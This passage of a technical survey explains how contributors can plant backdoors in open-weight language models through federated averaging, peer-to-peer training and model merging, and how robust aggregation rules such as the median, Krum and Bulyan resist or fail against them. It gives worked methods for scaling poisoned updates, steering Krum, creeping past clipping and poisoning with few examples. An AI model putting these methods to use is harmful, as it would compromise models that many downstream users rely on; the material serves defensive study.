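# Poisoning risks in decentralized and community fine-tuning of open-weight models

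## How people fine-tune and combine open-weight models together

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and change it. Many people who don't know each other change these models, and they often combine their changes into one shared model. Any contributor can then affect the whole model, including by planting a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen word or feature. Everyone who uses the shared model gets the backdoor too. How easily this happens, and who can notice it, depends on how the group combines its changes. A server can average them, peers can swap changes and average them among themselves, or someone can download finished models and add them together.

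### Open weights, fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model is a file of numbers, called weights, arranged in matrices. Even a fairly small model has several billion weights, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts text well. Developers can publish the weights without disclosing how they produced them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, and none included the account of training data that the definition requires. So a person who downloads a model has all of its weights but little evidence of what produced them. Inspecting the weights doesn't help much, since a behaviour usually depends on a great many of them at once.

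Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical questions or computer code. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), uses the term for any process that updates a model's parameters to suit a task, including supervised training on pairs of instructions and answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The survey excludes prompting, which changes a model's input but not its weights. This distinction matters for poisoning because a bad change to the weights is copied with the model file, so it can spread beyond the one conversation that a bad prompt would affect.

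Full fine-tuning may alter every weight, and it produces a file as large as the original. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is much cheaper. It freezes the original matrix $W_0$, which has $d_{out}$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns, and adds a trainable correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ has $d_{out}$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns. The rank $r$ is small, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling number. Training changes only $B$ and $A$. A LoRA adapter consists of one such pair of matrices for each layer the user chooses to adapt.

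A common matrix size in models of about seven billion parameters is 4,096 by 4,096, or 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ hold 65,536 numbers each, so the adapter needs 131,072 numbers for that matrix, or 1/128 of the original. The adapter can still shift every weight in the matrix, because the product $BA$ is also 4,096 by 4,096. The small rank limits the number of independent directions in which the shift can go.

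Fine-tuning a model with LoRA takes hardly any skill. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, a 2026 overview of LoRA, gives an example in which enabling it in a standard library takes two extra commands. By early 2026 Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, held hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, according to *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026). That study covered adapters for one base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct. It excluded adapters that lacked licence information or a particular file format, and a few whose matrices did not fit the stated base model or contained absurd values. This left 958 adapters, all made by Hugging Face users.

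### A server averages the updates

In federated learning a central server coordinates the work and the training data stay where they are. At the start of round $t$ the server sends the current weights $w^t$ to $n$ contributors. Contributor $i$ trains on its own $m_i$ examples, arrives at slightly different weights, and sends back the difference, its update $u_i$. The server then takes an average in which larger datasets count for more. This is federated averaging:

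$$w^{t+1} = w^t + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{m_i}{m}u_i, \qquad m = \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i$$

The cycle repeats for many rounds. If everybody holds the same amount of data, each update gets a weight of $1/n$.

The server receives all the updates but none of the data. Contributors receive the averaged model, but normally don't see one another's updates. Whoever runs the server decides which updates to include, and is the only party who can compare all $n$ of them to spot unusual ones. This is an advantage for defence, but plain averaging doesn't use it. The operator usually can't verify $m_i$, and plain averaging doesn't limit the size of an update, so a large enough one can outweigh all the others combined, however many there are.

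With LoRA there is a wrinkle. The weights in the formula are now the entries of $B$ and $A$, and averaging those separately is not the same as averaging the changes they make to the model. For two contributors with equal weight, averaging the factors gives

$$\frac{B_1+B_2}{2}\cdot\frac{A_1+A_2}{2} = \frac{1}{4}\left(B_1A_1 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1 + B_2A_2\right)$$

whereas the average of the two changes is $\frac{1}{2}(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2)$. Nobody trained the cross terms $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$. A server that screens the factors is therefore looking at different quantities from a server that screens the products, and the two may disagree about which contributor is the odd one out.

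### Peers average with their neighbours

Some groups have no server that every member would trust. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) consider organisations that cannot pool their clinical, financial or legal documents because of regulation or privacy. Such a group can use decentralized stochastic gradient descent. Stochastic gradient descent is the ordinary training procedure, which makes many small corrections to the model, each computed from a few examples. In the decentralized version, the participants, or nodes, form a network in which each has a fixed set of neighbours.

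Every round has three steps. Node $i$ trains on its private data and reaches intermediate weights $\theta_i^{t+1/2}$. It sends these to all its neighbours and receives theirs. Then it averages what it has received with its own:

$$\theta_i^{t+1} = \frac{1}{|N_i|+1}\left(\theta_i^{t+1/2} + \sum_{j \in N_i}\theta_j^{t+1/2}\right)$$

where $N_i$ is the set of its neighbours. The result is the starting point for the next round. When the nodes use LoRA they all begin from the same frozen model, and only the adapter weights travel.

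A node receives adapters only from its neighbours, but more distant nodes still affect it because each neighbour has already mixed in what its own neighbours sent. The work of a node three links away arrives after three rounds, through two intermediaries. A poisoned adapter's influence spreads the same way, and honest intermediaries pass it on unknowingly. Each node chooses what to accept, and none can compare an adapter with all the others, as a server could. Training may end with $n$ similar models rather than a single shared one.

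### Someone merges finished models

Merging needs no joint training. A person picks several models that other people have fine-tuned from the same base and combines the files. *Model Merging* (2026) calls this by far the most widely adopted kind of merging in the open-source community, and notes that practitioners often have no access to the data behind the models they use. Its example is merging a coding model with a Japanese-language model to get one that can code in Japanese.

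The arithmetic starts from the task vector, which is a fine-tuned model's weights minus those of the base: $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{base}$. The merger adds the task vectors back to the base, each multiplied by a merging coefficient:

$$\theta_{merged} = \theta_{base} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\tau_i$$

If every $\lambda_i$ equals $1/n$, the base cancels out and the merged model is the plain average of the $n$ models, which is equivalent to one round of equal-weight federated averaging. The coefficients can take other values, and Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Unalignment Against Large Language Models*, give a more general formula in which whoever merges the models may also trim or rescale the task vectors before combining them. Named merging methods differ mainly in how they prepare the task vectors and set the coefficients. *A Systematic Study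 of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) merged up to twelve public models at a time and settled on a scaling factor of 1.0 for simple task-vector addition and 0.1 for a method that first trims the vectors. A contributor's influence on the merged model thus depends on a coefficient that someone else chooses, quite possibly by trying several values.

Users can merge models quickly with MergeKit, the usual program, by writing a short configuration file that lists the source models and the rule for combining them. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), the program loads the models, matches their matrices by name, applies the rule and writes out a new model, with no retraining. People have a clear incentive to merge models because the result takes no more compute to run than any one of the source models, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that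 merged models have reached the top of public leaderboards.

Merges can also fail when no one has tampered with them. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) reports a check of 80 randomly chosen public adapters, 40 from each of two model families. Only 6 would have worked with the specific base model chosen for their family. Some of the rest were valid adapters for a closely related version. Because such mismatches are common, a broken merge is poor evidence of an attack.

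The person merging models sees the finished files and whatever documentation, if any, their makers chose to write. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that 67% had a model card, the hub's main form of documentation. The person merging alone decides which models to include, and the makers may never learn that their work was used.

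People upload merged models, and others fine-tune or merge them again. Laufer and colleagues traced these lineages using the parent models recorded in the hub's metadata. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants, in a family tree five generations deep. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two derivations away from an original. A user of such a model relies on people two or three steps back whose names they have probably never seen.

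The numbers have grown since. Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 3,192,960 models in late 2026. Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, had 151,448 derivatives on the hub by August, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day, according to a Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes. Alibaba's own figure that month, which Fortune (2026) reported, was more than 300,000, perhaps because the company counts copies elsewhere too. For a single model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Chen and colleagues counted over 160 merged derivatives. That is small beside the 2,625 fine-tunes of the same model in the family tree on Hugging Face's *Qwen-2.5-7B-BLOCK-FT* page, but any of those fine-tunes could go into the next merge. (The page belongs to one of them. Its documentation file is empty.)

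These totals overstate how exposed people are, because hardly anyone uses most of the models. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news article on Hugging Face's summer report, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. A poisoned upload does no harm if nobody uses it, but it could affect many people if it is included in a popular merge.

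### Counting contributors and describing an attacker

The same terms and notation apply to all three settings. A contributor is anyone who supplies an update, an adapter or a finished model to a shared result, and $n$ is the number of contributors. Honest contributors follow the agreed procedure. A Byzantine contributor, a term from distributed computing, may send anything, whether from malice or because a machine has failed, and $f$ is the number of contributors assumed to be Byzantine. An aggregation rule is the function that combines the $n$ updates into one; averaging is the simplest. The designer of a defence chooses $f$ rather than measuring it, and the guarantee holds only if the true number of Byzantine contributors is no higher.

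The meaning of $n$ differs slightly between settings. With a central server, it is the number of contributors in the round, and in a merge it is the number of models being combined, which may be two or three. In a peer-to-peer network, the number of neighbours each node has matters more than the total number of nodes. One attacker in a network of sixteen is a small minority, but it supplies a third of what a node receives if it is one of that node's three neighbours. Biswas and colleagues therefore assume an honest majority in every neighbourhood, which is a stronger assumption than an honest majority overall.

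The number $f$ doesn't specify what the attackers can do, so a defence also needs a threat model, which describes the attacker it is meant to stop. Much of the disagreement between published results comes from differences in their threat models. A threat model covers, among other things, what the attacker controls. Li and colleagues distinguish attackers who can only slip examples into the training data, attackers who can edit weights directly, attackers who publish an adapter and wait for downloads, and attackers who can only upload data to a commercial fine-tuning service. Corrupting the examples is called data poisoning, and altering the submitted weights is called model poisoning. Contributors train on their own machines in all three settings, so a cautious defender has to allow for both.

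Papers also vary widely in what they assume the attacker knows about the task, the other contributors' data, the training or merging method, and the defence. Biswas and colleagues assume that the attackers know the network, the defence and one another, but not the honest nodes' data. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker fully controls one model but doesn't know which models it will be merged with, how they will be merged, or which detector will inspect it. For community projects that publish their code, it seems safer to assume that the attacker knows the defence.

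The last part is how many identities the attacker holds, which is easy to overlook and is missing from Li and colleagues' otherwise thorough list of goals, access and knowledge. Both $n$ and $f$ count identities, not people, so someone who joins under ten names adds ten to $f$. This is called a Sybil attack. Suppose a project has 20 honest contributors and a rule that works as long as fewer than half of all contributors are Byzantine. An attacker can break that assumption by opening 20 accounts. This is of little concern among a few hospitals that have signed contracts with one another. But Hugging Face (2026) reports that its hub had 13 million users in 2025, and extra accounts on a hub like that are easy to create. Whoever admits the contributors therefore has to keep $f$ small before any aggregation rule is applied.

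## What a hidden behaviour is and how one contributor can plant it

A backdoor's trigger is the word or feature that switches it on. Without the trigger, the model works normally. The trigger may be a rare string of characters, but Li and colleagues point out that a topic or a switch of language can also serve. Sometimes the victim supplies the trigger without knowing it. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) planted a backdoor in a word predictor so that it finished certain ordinary sentences with a word the attacker chose. They also made an image classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds.

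A contributor who only wants to do damage can make the shared model worse at everything by sending random numbers. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, call this an untargeted attack and consider it easier to detect than a backdoor, because performance on the main task drops. A backdoor doesn't cause that drop, and the defender usually doesn't know what to test for.

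Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests in general, without a trigger. Li and colleagues call this safety alignment drift. It doesn't require an attacker, since even harmless training examples could cause it in their tests.

A backdoor consists only of weights, unlike malware in a model file, which is code that runs when someone loads the file. But a backdoor can have similar effects if the model controls a computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained command-line agents that responded to a trigger by writing a command to download and run an attacker's script.

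### Measuring a backdoor

The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, define it in roughly this way:

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr_{x}\left[M(T(x)) \in \mathcal{B}\right]$$

Here $x$ is a test input, $T$ adds the trigger, $M$ is the model and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of outputs the attacker wants. Leaving out $T$ gives the rate without the trigger, or clean ASR. An ASR means little without the clean ASR, because a model that misbehaves on half of all inputs would have an ASR of about 50% even if the trigger had no effect.

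In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models in a simulated federation of ten contributors, up to four of them malicious, with a server that used plain averaging. One attack tried to make a Llama model comply with harmful requests. The model complied 44% of the time both with and without the trigger, so the trigger made no difference. When the same kind of attack aimed at negative-sounding replies instead, the model produced them 92% of the time with the trigger and 3% without it.

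The negative replies are clearly a backdoor. The 44% rate without the trigger reflects a general loss of refusals, which is harmful but hardly hidden, since anyone who tries some harmful requests will notice it. The attackers seem to have caused this loss, because the rate fell to 1% under a defence designed to screen out their updates.

ASR also depends on how many attempts are counted. Hu and colleagues gave their agents 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any of them produced the attacker's command. With one kind of trigger, their largest model reached 92.7% by that measure and 50.9% on a single attempt. They prefer the higher figure because an agent in use may encounter the trigger many times. That is reasonable, but the higher figure can't be compared with single-attempt figures from other papers.

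### Poisoned data and altered weights

An attacker who poisons only the data still follows the training procedure, while one who poisons the model can submit any weights they choose. In an image task tested by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an attacker controlling 1% of the participants did as well by model poisoning as one controlling 20% did by data poisoning. In a word prediction task with about 80,000 participants, model poisoning reached 50% success with 8 attackers. Data poisoning needed 400 according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of participants, or about 2,000, according to its results. By either figure, data poisoning needed at least 50 times as many attackers.

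### Why averaging gives no protection

Altering the weights is so effective because an average has no limit on how far one member can pull it. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single Byzantine contributor can make any weighted sum of updates equal any vector $U$. The proof takes one line. Suppose that the server computes $\sum_i \lambda_i u_i$ and none of the weights $\lambda_i$ is zero. The Byzantine contributor, number $n$, sends

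$$u_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i u_i\right)$$

and everything the honest contributors sent cancels out.

Suppose ten contributors have equal weight, and nine honest ones each propose changing a single number in the model by +1. An attacker who wants the average change to be −5 sends −59, which brings the total to −50. With a hundred contributors, the attacker would just send a larger negative number. Weighting contributors by the size of their datasets, as federated averaging does, doesn't help either.

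The proof assumes an attacker who sees the other updates before sending its own. Blanchard and colleagues were also mainly worried about attackers who stop training from converging. An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor must be more careful, because the model has to keep working.

### Scaling an update

Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that the attacker can manage without seeing the other updates if training is nearly finished. The attacker takes the current shared model $w^t$ and makes a backdoored version $X$ that still does its main task well. It then sends the difference multiplied by $n$, that is, $u_n = n(X - w^t)$. After averaging with equal weights, the new model is

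$$w^{t+1} = w^t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}u_i + (X - w^t) = X + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}u_i$$

*Attack of the Tails* (2020) explains that when the shared model has nearly converged, an honest contributor sends back roughly the model it received. The remaining sum is therefore small, and the shared model becomes almost exactly $X$.

Suppose again that $n = 10$. One weight of the shared model is 2.00, and the backdoor requires it to be 2.50. The nine honest updates to this weight are small, some positive and some negative, and add up to 0.02. If the attacker sends its change of 0.50 unscaled, the average change is $(0.02 + 0.50)/10 = 0.052$, and the weight moves to 2.052, about a tenth of the way. If the attacker multiplies its change by 10 and sends 5.00, the average change is 0.502 and the weight moves to 2.502.

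Scaling the update is less accurate early in training, when the honest contributors still propose similar large changes. If each of the nine proposes 0.30, the scaled update moves the weight to 2.77, well past the target.

In experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, one attacker in a single training round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on the main task. Data poisoning without scaling up the attacker's model update failed under the same conditions.

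### Limiting the length of updates

An update ten times the normal length is easy to spot and easy to shorten. Sun and colleagues tested norm clipping, in which the server sets a maximum length $M$ and shrinks anything longer:

$$\text{clip}(u_i) = \frac{u_i}{\max(1, \lVert u_i\rVert / M)}$$

The length $\lVert u_i\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the update's squared entries. Clipping keeps the update's direction. In an equal-weight average of clipped updates, one contributor can move the model by at most $M/n$ in a round.

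The test used digits handwritten by 3,383 people. Each round had thirty contributors, including one attacker who tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates had a length below 2. Clipping updates to a maximum length of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on the main task. A maximum of 5 didn't stop it, although adding a little random noise to the clipped updates helped. The attack also got weaker once attackers made up less than 1% of all contributors.

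Bagdasaryan and colleagues found clipping less effective for word prediction. With 50 attackers among 1,000 contributors in a round, some backdoors survived clipping, and limits tight enough to stop them also damaged the main task. The two experiments differ in task, model and share of attackers, so their results don't contradict each other. But a limit that works in one project may well fail in another, and Sun and colleagues don't give a method for choosing one.

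Clipping's larger weakness is that it limits only how far an attacker can move the model in one round, and the attacker may take part in many. In the example with ten contributors, an unscaled attacker closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each round, as long as the honest updates cancel out. It covers 65% of the distance from 2.00 to 2.50 after ten rounds and 88% after twenty, without needing to send a change larger than 0.50. Sun and colleagues suspected that an attacker with several rounds could do better than the attacks they had tried.

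Some evidence suggests that scaling matters less than it first appeared. In *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), multiplying the malicious weights by 5 or 10 raised the ASR only slightly and made the model less accurate. The attackers in *FedGraph* multiplied their updates by just 1.2 over 20 rounds and still reached the 92% ASR, although up to 40% of contributors were malicious, which is a high share.

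A lone attacker who doesn't scale up their model updates has to take part often. That is difficult when a server picks 100 people from more than 80,000 for each round, as in the word-prediction task of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, but much easier in a community project where the same ten people contribute every time.

### What makes a backdoor fade or last

After the attacker leaves, honest training keeps changing the weights and may overwrite the backdoor. How fast this happens seems to depend mostly on whether the honest data contain anything like the trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor for green cars faded faster than one for cars in front of striped walls, probably because green cars look more like the honest contributors' pictures. In their word predictor, backdoors triggered by common sentences also faded sooner than those triggered by unusual ones. The weights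 that represent a rare word changed only when somebody's data contained that word.

Backdoors planted in the first rounds, when honest updates were large and similar, soon disappeared, but those planted late in training tended to last. A project is therefore most vulnerable when it keeps updating a finished model, because honest updates are then small and an attacker can always join another round.

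Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor in a language model by poisoning about 90 (2%) of the 4,500 examples that taught it to refuse harmful requests. The attack success rate (ASR) was above 90%. Clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, then brought the ASR close to zero.

But the backdoor was still partly there, though a test after the clean stage would have missed it. On a small Qwen model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the later preference pairs gave an attack success rate of nearly 100%, whereas an attacker who poisoned only the preference pairs needed to poison 2% of them. With a different method of preference training, poisoning either set alone had little effect, but poisoning both revived the backdoor.

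The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, barely faded. Its ASR was 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after three successive stages of clean training. Hu and colleagues suggest that this training taught the model to use tools without correcting what it had learned about the trigger. That fits the older experiments, since Sanderson and colleagues' clean data dealt directly with the behaviour that the backdoor had changed. But the amounts of poison also differ enormously. Hu and colleagues' poison made up 0.1% of the training text, or roughly 500,000 documents.

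A merged model may get no further training. Unless somebody fine-tunes it, a backdoor that survives the merge has no reason to fade.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned samples for a large model as for a small one. Researchers had previously described the strength of data poisoning by the percentage of the data an attacker controls, which implied that large models were safer because a fixed percentage of a huge dataset is more than most attackers could supply. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each was trained on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter,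 so the larger models got far more clean text. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount.

The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each dataset and repeated every combination three times, producing 72 models. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. They measured perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's normal training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

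In a smaller part of the study, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

So extra clean data is a poor defence in fine-tuning as well. But these tests didn't compare models of different sizes, and the figure of 250 applies to producing gibberish through pretraining and isn't a general threshold. All the examples also went into a single training run. In a federation, each contributor trains separately and the server averages the updates, so an attacker there could need a quite different number of examples.

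Later experiments support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed varies widely. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a backdoor meant to make an agent issue a hidden tool call. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an ASR of 90%, even when they made up almost half the data. Success became common at about 1,000. For LoRA adapters, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that about 23 examples were enough on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 15 on a 7-billion-parameter one, so the larger model was easier to poison.

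Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents with their harder target, an agent that runs the attacker's command. The attack success rate was 0% in all five runs, on models from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. None of the runs was repeated, but 2,500 documents did little better. The amount of poison a backdoor needs evidently depends on what it has to make the model do. Training progress matters as well as model size, according to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026).

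The rule also has a clear exception. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a poison that was a faint bias spread over many examples. They found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so in this case the poison's effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number.

Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers. Every request contained a trigger, and the lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary number lists, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts with the trigger and to none without it.

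Their explanation is that the poisoned lists alone don't let the model tell whether the German goes with the trigger or with the task of listing numbers. The clean lists settle the matter, because they show the same task without the trigger. They express this in a simple formula for the strength $L$ of the backdoor, from 0 to 1:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constant $a$ represents the model's resistance to linking the German with the task, and $c$ its resistance to linking the German with the trigger. Clarke and colleagues chose $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ for illustration. With these values and $q = 1$, adding the 100,000 clean lists raises $L$ from 0.03 to 0.76. As $n_c$ grows, the last term vanishes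 and only the number of poisoned examples matters, much as Souly and colleagues found.

In a community project, a contributor's dataset may look harmless in a trial run and still produce a backdoor once it is combined with everyone else's data. Clarke and colleagues mixed all their examples into one training set, so it remains open whether averaging a poisoned adapter with clean ones can have the same effect.

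## How the robust aggregation rules work

A robust aggregation rule combines the same $n$ updates as plain averaging but limits how far a few Byzantine contributors can move the result. Some rules take a middle value, and others throw out or shorten updates that lie far from the rest.

A small example can illustrate most of the rules. Five contributors each propose a change to one weight. The four honest ones send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and their mean, 1.05, is the value the server is meant to recover. If the fifth is an attacker who sends 10, the mean rises to 2.84. A more careful attacker sends 1.25, just above the honest range, and the mean is 1.09. Plain averaging therefore handles the careful attacker quite well, and a robust rule may do worse.

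### Taking the middle of each weight

The coordinate-wise median treats every weight separately. For weight number $k$, the server sorts the $n$ proposed changes and takes the middle one:

$$[\text{median}(u_1,\dots,u_n)]_k = \text{median}\left([u_1]_k,\dots,[u_n]_k\right)$$

In the example, the median is 1.1 whether the attacker sends 10 or 1.25. It depends only on which side of the median the attacker's number falls, so sending a larger number gains the attacker nothing.

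The coordinate-wise trimmed mean also sorts the values for each weight. It then drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest and averages the rest. If $x_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th smallest value, the result is

$$\frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{j=f+1}^{n-f}x_{(j)}$$

With $f=1$ the server drops 0.9 and the attacker's value, and the mean of the other three is again 1.1. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean requires the server to choose $f$, and if it chooses too low a value, an attacker's value can remain in the average. If a second attacker also sends 10 and the server still assumes $f=1$, one 10 remains and the trimmed mean rises to 3.33. The median of the six values is 1.15.

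*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analysed both rules for multi-round training. It also proposed a single-round version, similar to model merging, in which contributors finish training separately and the server takes the median of their models.

Both rules take little compute. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median's compute grows in proportion to $dn$, where $d$ is the number of weights in an update, and the trimmed mean's in proportion to $dn\log n$.

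Handling each weight separately can erase everyone's work when contributors work on different things. Suppose three honest contributors send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each weight has one proposal of 1 and two of 0, so the median and the trimmed mean with $f=1$ are both (0, 0, 0).

LoRA adds a second difficulty. Egger, Bakshi and Bitar (2025), in *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, point out that robust rules are usually non-linear, so their output may lie outside the space the inputs span. If a server takes the median of several products $BA$, the result generally has a higher rank than any of them and no longer fits in a small adapter. Their own method handles a related problem by having contributors send only a few numbers, which measure change along shared random directions. The server applies the rule to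 those numbers and rebuilds the update from the result.

### The geometric median

The geometric median treats each update as a single point and looks for the place with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\text{GM}(u_1,\dots,u_n) = \arg\min_{v}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert v-u_i\rVert$$

The ordinary mean minimises the total *squared* distance to the updates, so a distant update pulls it strongly. If the distances are not squared, every update pulls with the same strength, however far away it is.

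For single numbers, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the example again gives 1.1. With many weights, it differs from the coordinate-wise median. The three updates that cancelled out under the coordinate-wise median have a geometric median of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which keeps a third of each contributor's change.

No general formula gives the geometric median directly, so servers approximate it. A common method starts from a guess and repeatedly takes a weighted average, weighting each update by one divided by its distance from the current guess. In the example with 10, one step moves the guess from the mean of 2.84 to 1.58, and further steps bring it close to 1.1. Allouah and colleagues give the running time as roughly $dn + d/\epsilon^2$ for an approximation of accuracy $\epsilon$.

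### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum picks one contributor's update and uses it as the whole result. Blanchard and colleagues arrived at it through two simpler ideas that don't work well enough.

One idea is for the server to pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This is always the update nearest the mean, so two attackers can defeat the rule together. If a sixth contributor joins the example and the two attackers send 100 and 20.84, the mean of all six is exactly 20.84, and the server picks the second attacker's update. The other idea is for the server to check every possible group of $n-f$ updates and choose the most tightly packed one. This better resists attackers who send updates far from the honest ones, but with 50 contributors and $f=10$ there are more than ten billion groups to check.

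Krum keeps the distances and ignores the remote updates. Each update gets a score:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j\in C_i}\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert^2$$

Here $C_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to $u_i$. The server picks the update with the lowest score and breaks ties in favor of the lower-numbered contributor. The rule needs $n > 2f+2$, so handling one attacker takes at least five contributors. Because the server compares every pair of updates, the computation grows with $dn^2$. Ten contributors make 45 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500.

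In the example, Krum scores each update against its two nearest neighbours. When the attacker sends 10, the updates 1.0 and 1.1 tie with a score of $0.1^2+0.1^2=0.02$, and Krum picks 1.0 if its contributor has the lower number. The attacker's update scores about 157.

When the attacker sends 1.25, the score of 1.2 falls to $0.05^2+0.1^2=0.0125$, the lowest of all, so Krum picks 1.2. Krum rejects the attacker's own update, which scores 0.025, but the attacker has still steered the result by making the most extreme honest update look like the most typical one. A maintainer who checked the selected update would find that it came from an honest contributor.

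Small differences in how Krum is defined can change what it picks. Allouah and colleagues count one more neighbour than Blanchard and colleagues did, as does *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026). With three neighbours, Krum picks 1.1 instead of 1.2 in the second case. Egger and colleagues use the original number of neighbours but don't square the distances, which still gives 1.2. Results for "Krum" in two papers may therefore come from slightly different rules.

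Krum also discards every update except the one with the lowest score. Multi-Krum instead averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. With $m=n-f=4$, it excludes the attacker's update of 10 and recovers the honest mean of 1.05 exactly. When the attacker sends 1.25 instead, Multi-Krum does worse than the median. The honest update of 0.9 then has the highest score, so Multi-Krum drops it, keeps the attacker's and returns 1.14.

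Blanchard and colleagues described a slower version of Multi-Krum, which runs Krum, removes the update it selects, and repeats. They left open whether simply taking the $m$ updates with the lowest scores is safe. In 2026, Bareilles and colleagues proved that it is. They note that practitioners had by then long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum.

### Bulyan

Krum and Multi-Krum score an update by its total distance from others, which can hide a large change to one weight. The rank-16 adapter described earlier has 131,072 numbers for a single matrix. If two honest adapters typically differ by 0.01 in each number, the distance between them is $0.01\times\sqrt{131{,}072}$, or about 3.6. An attacker could copy an honest adapter and change one number by 3.6, about 360 times the usual difference. The altered copy would be no further from the original than another honest adapter typically is.

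Bulyan, a rule from 2018, deals with this in two stages. The server first runs Krum repeatedly, setting each winner aside, until it has selected $n-2f$ updates. Then, for each weight, it averages the $n-4f$ selected values closest to their median. The first stage removes updates that are far from the others overall, and the second removes outlying values for individual weights.

Bulyan needs $n\ge 4f+3$, so tolerating one attacker takes at least seven contributors, and the five-value example is too small. Even with seven, the first stage runs short of updates, because each selection leaves one fewer to choose from. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives Krum's minimum as $2f+3$ updates. Some versions therefore stop after $n-2f-2$ selections, which for seven contributors means three instead of five.

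### Centered clipping

The clipping that Sun and colleagues tested limits an update's length. Centered clipping limits its distance from a reference point $v$, normally the server's result from the previous round. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, define one step as

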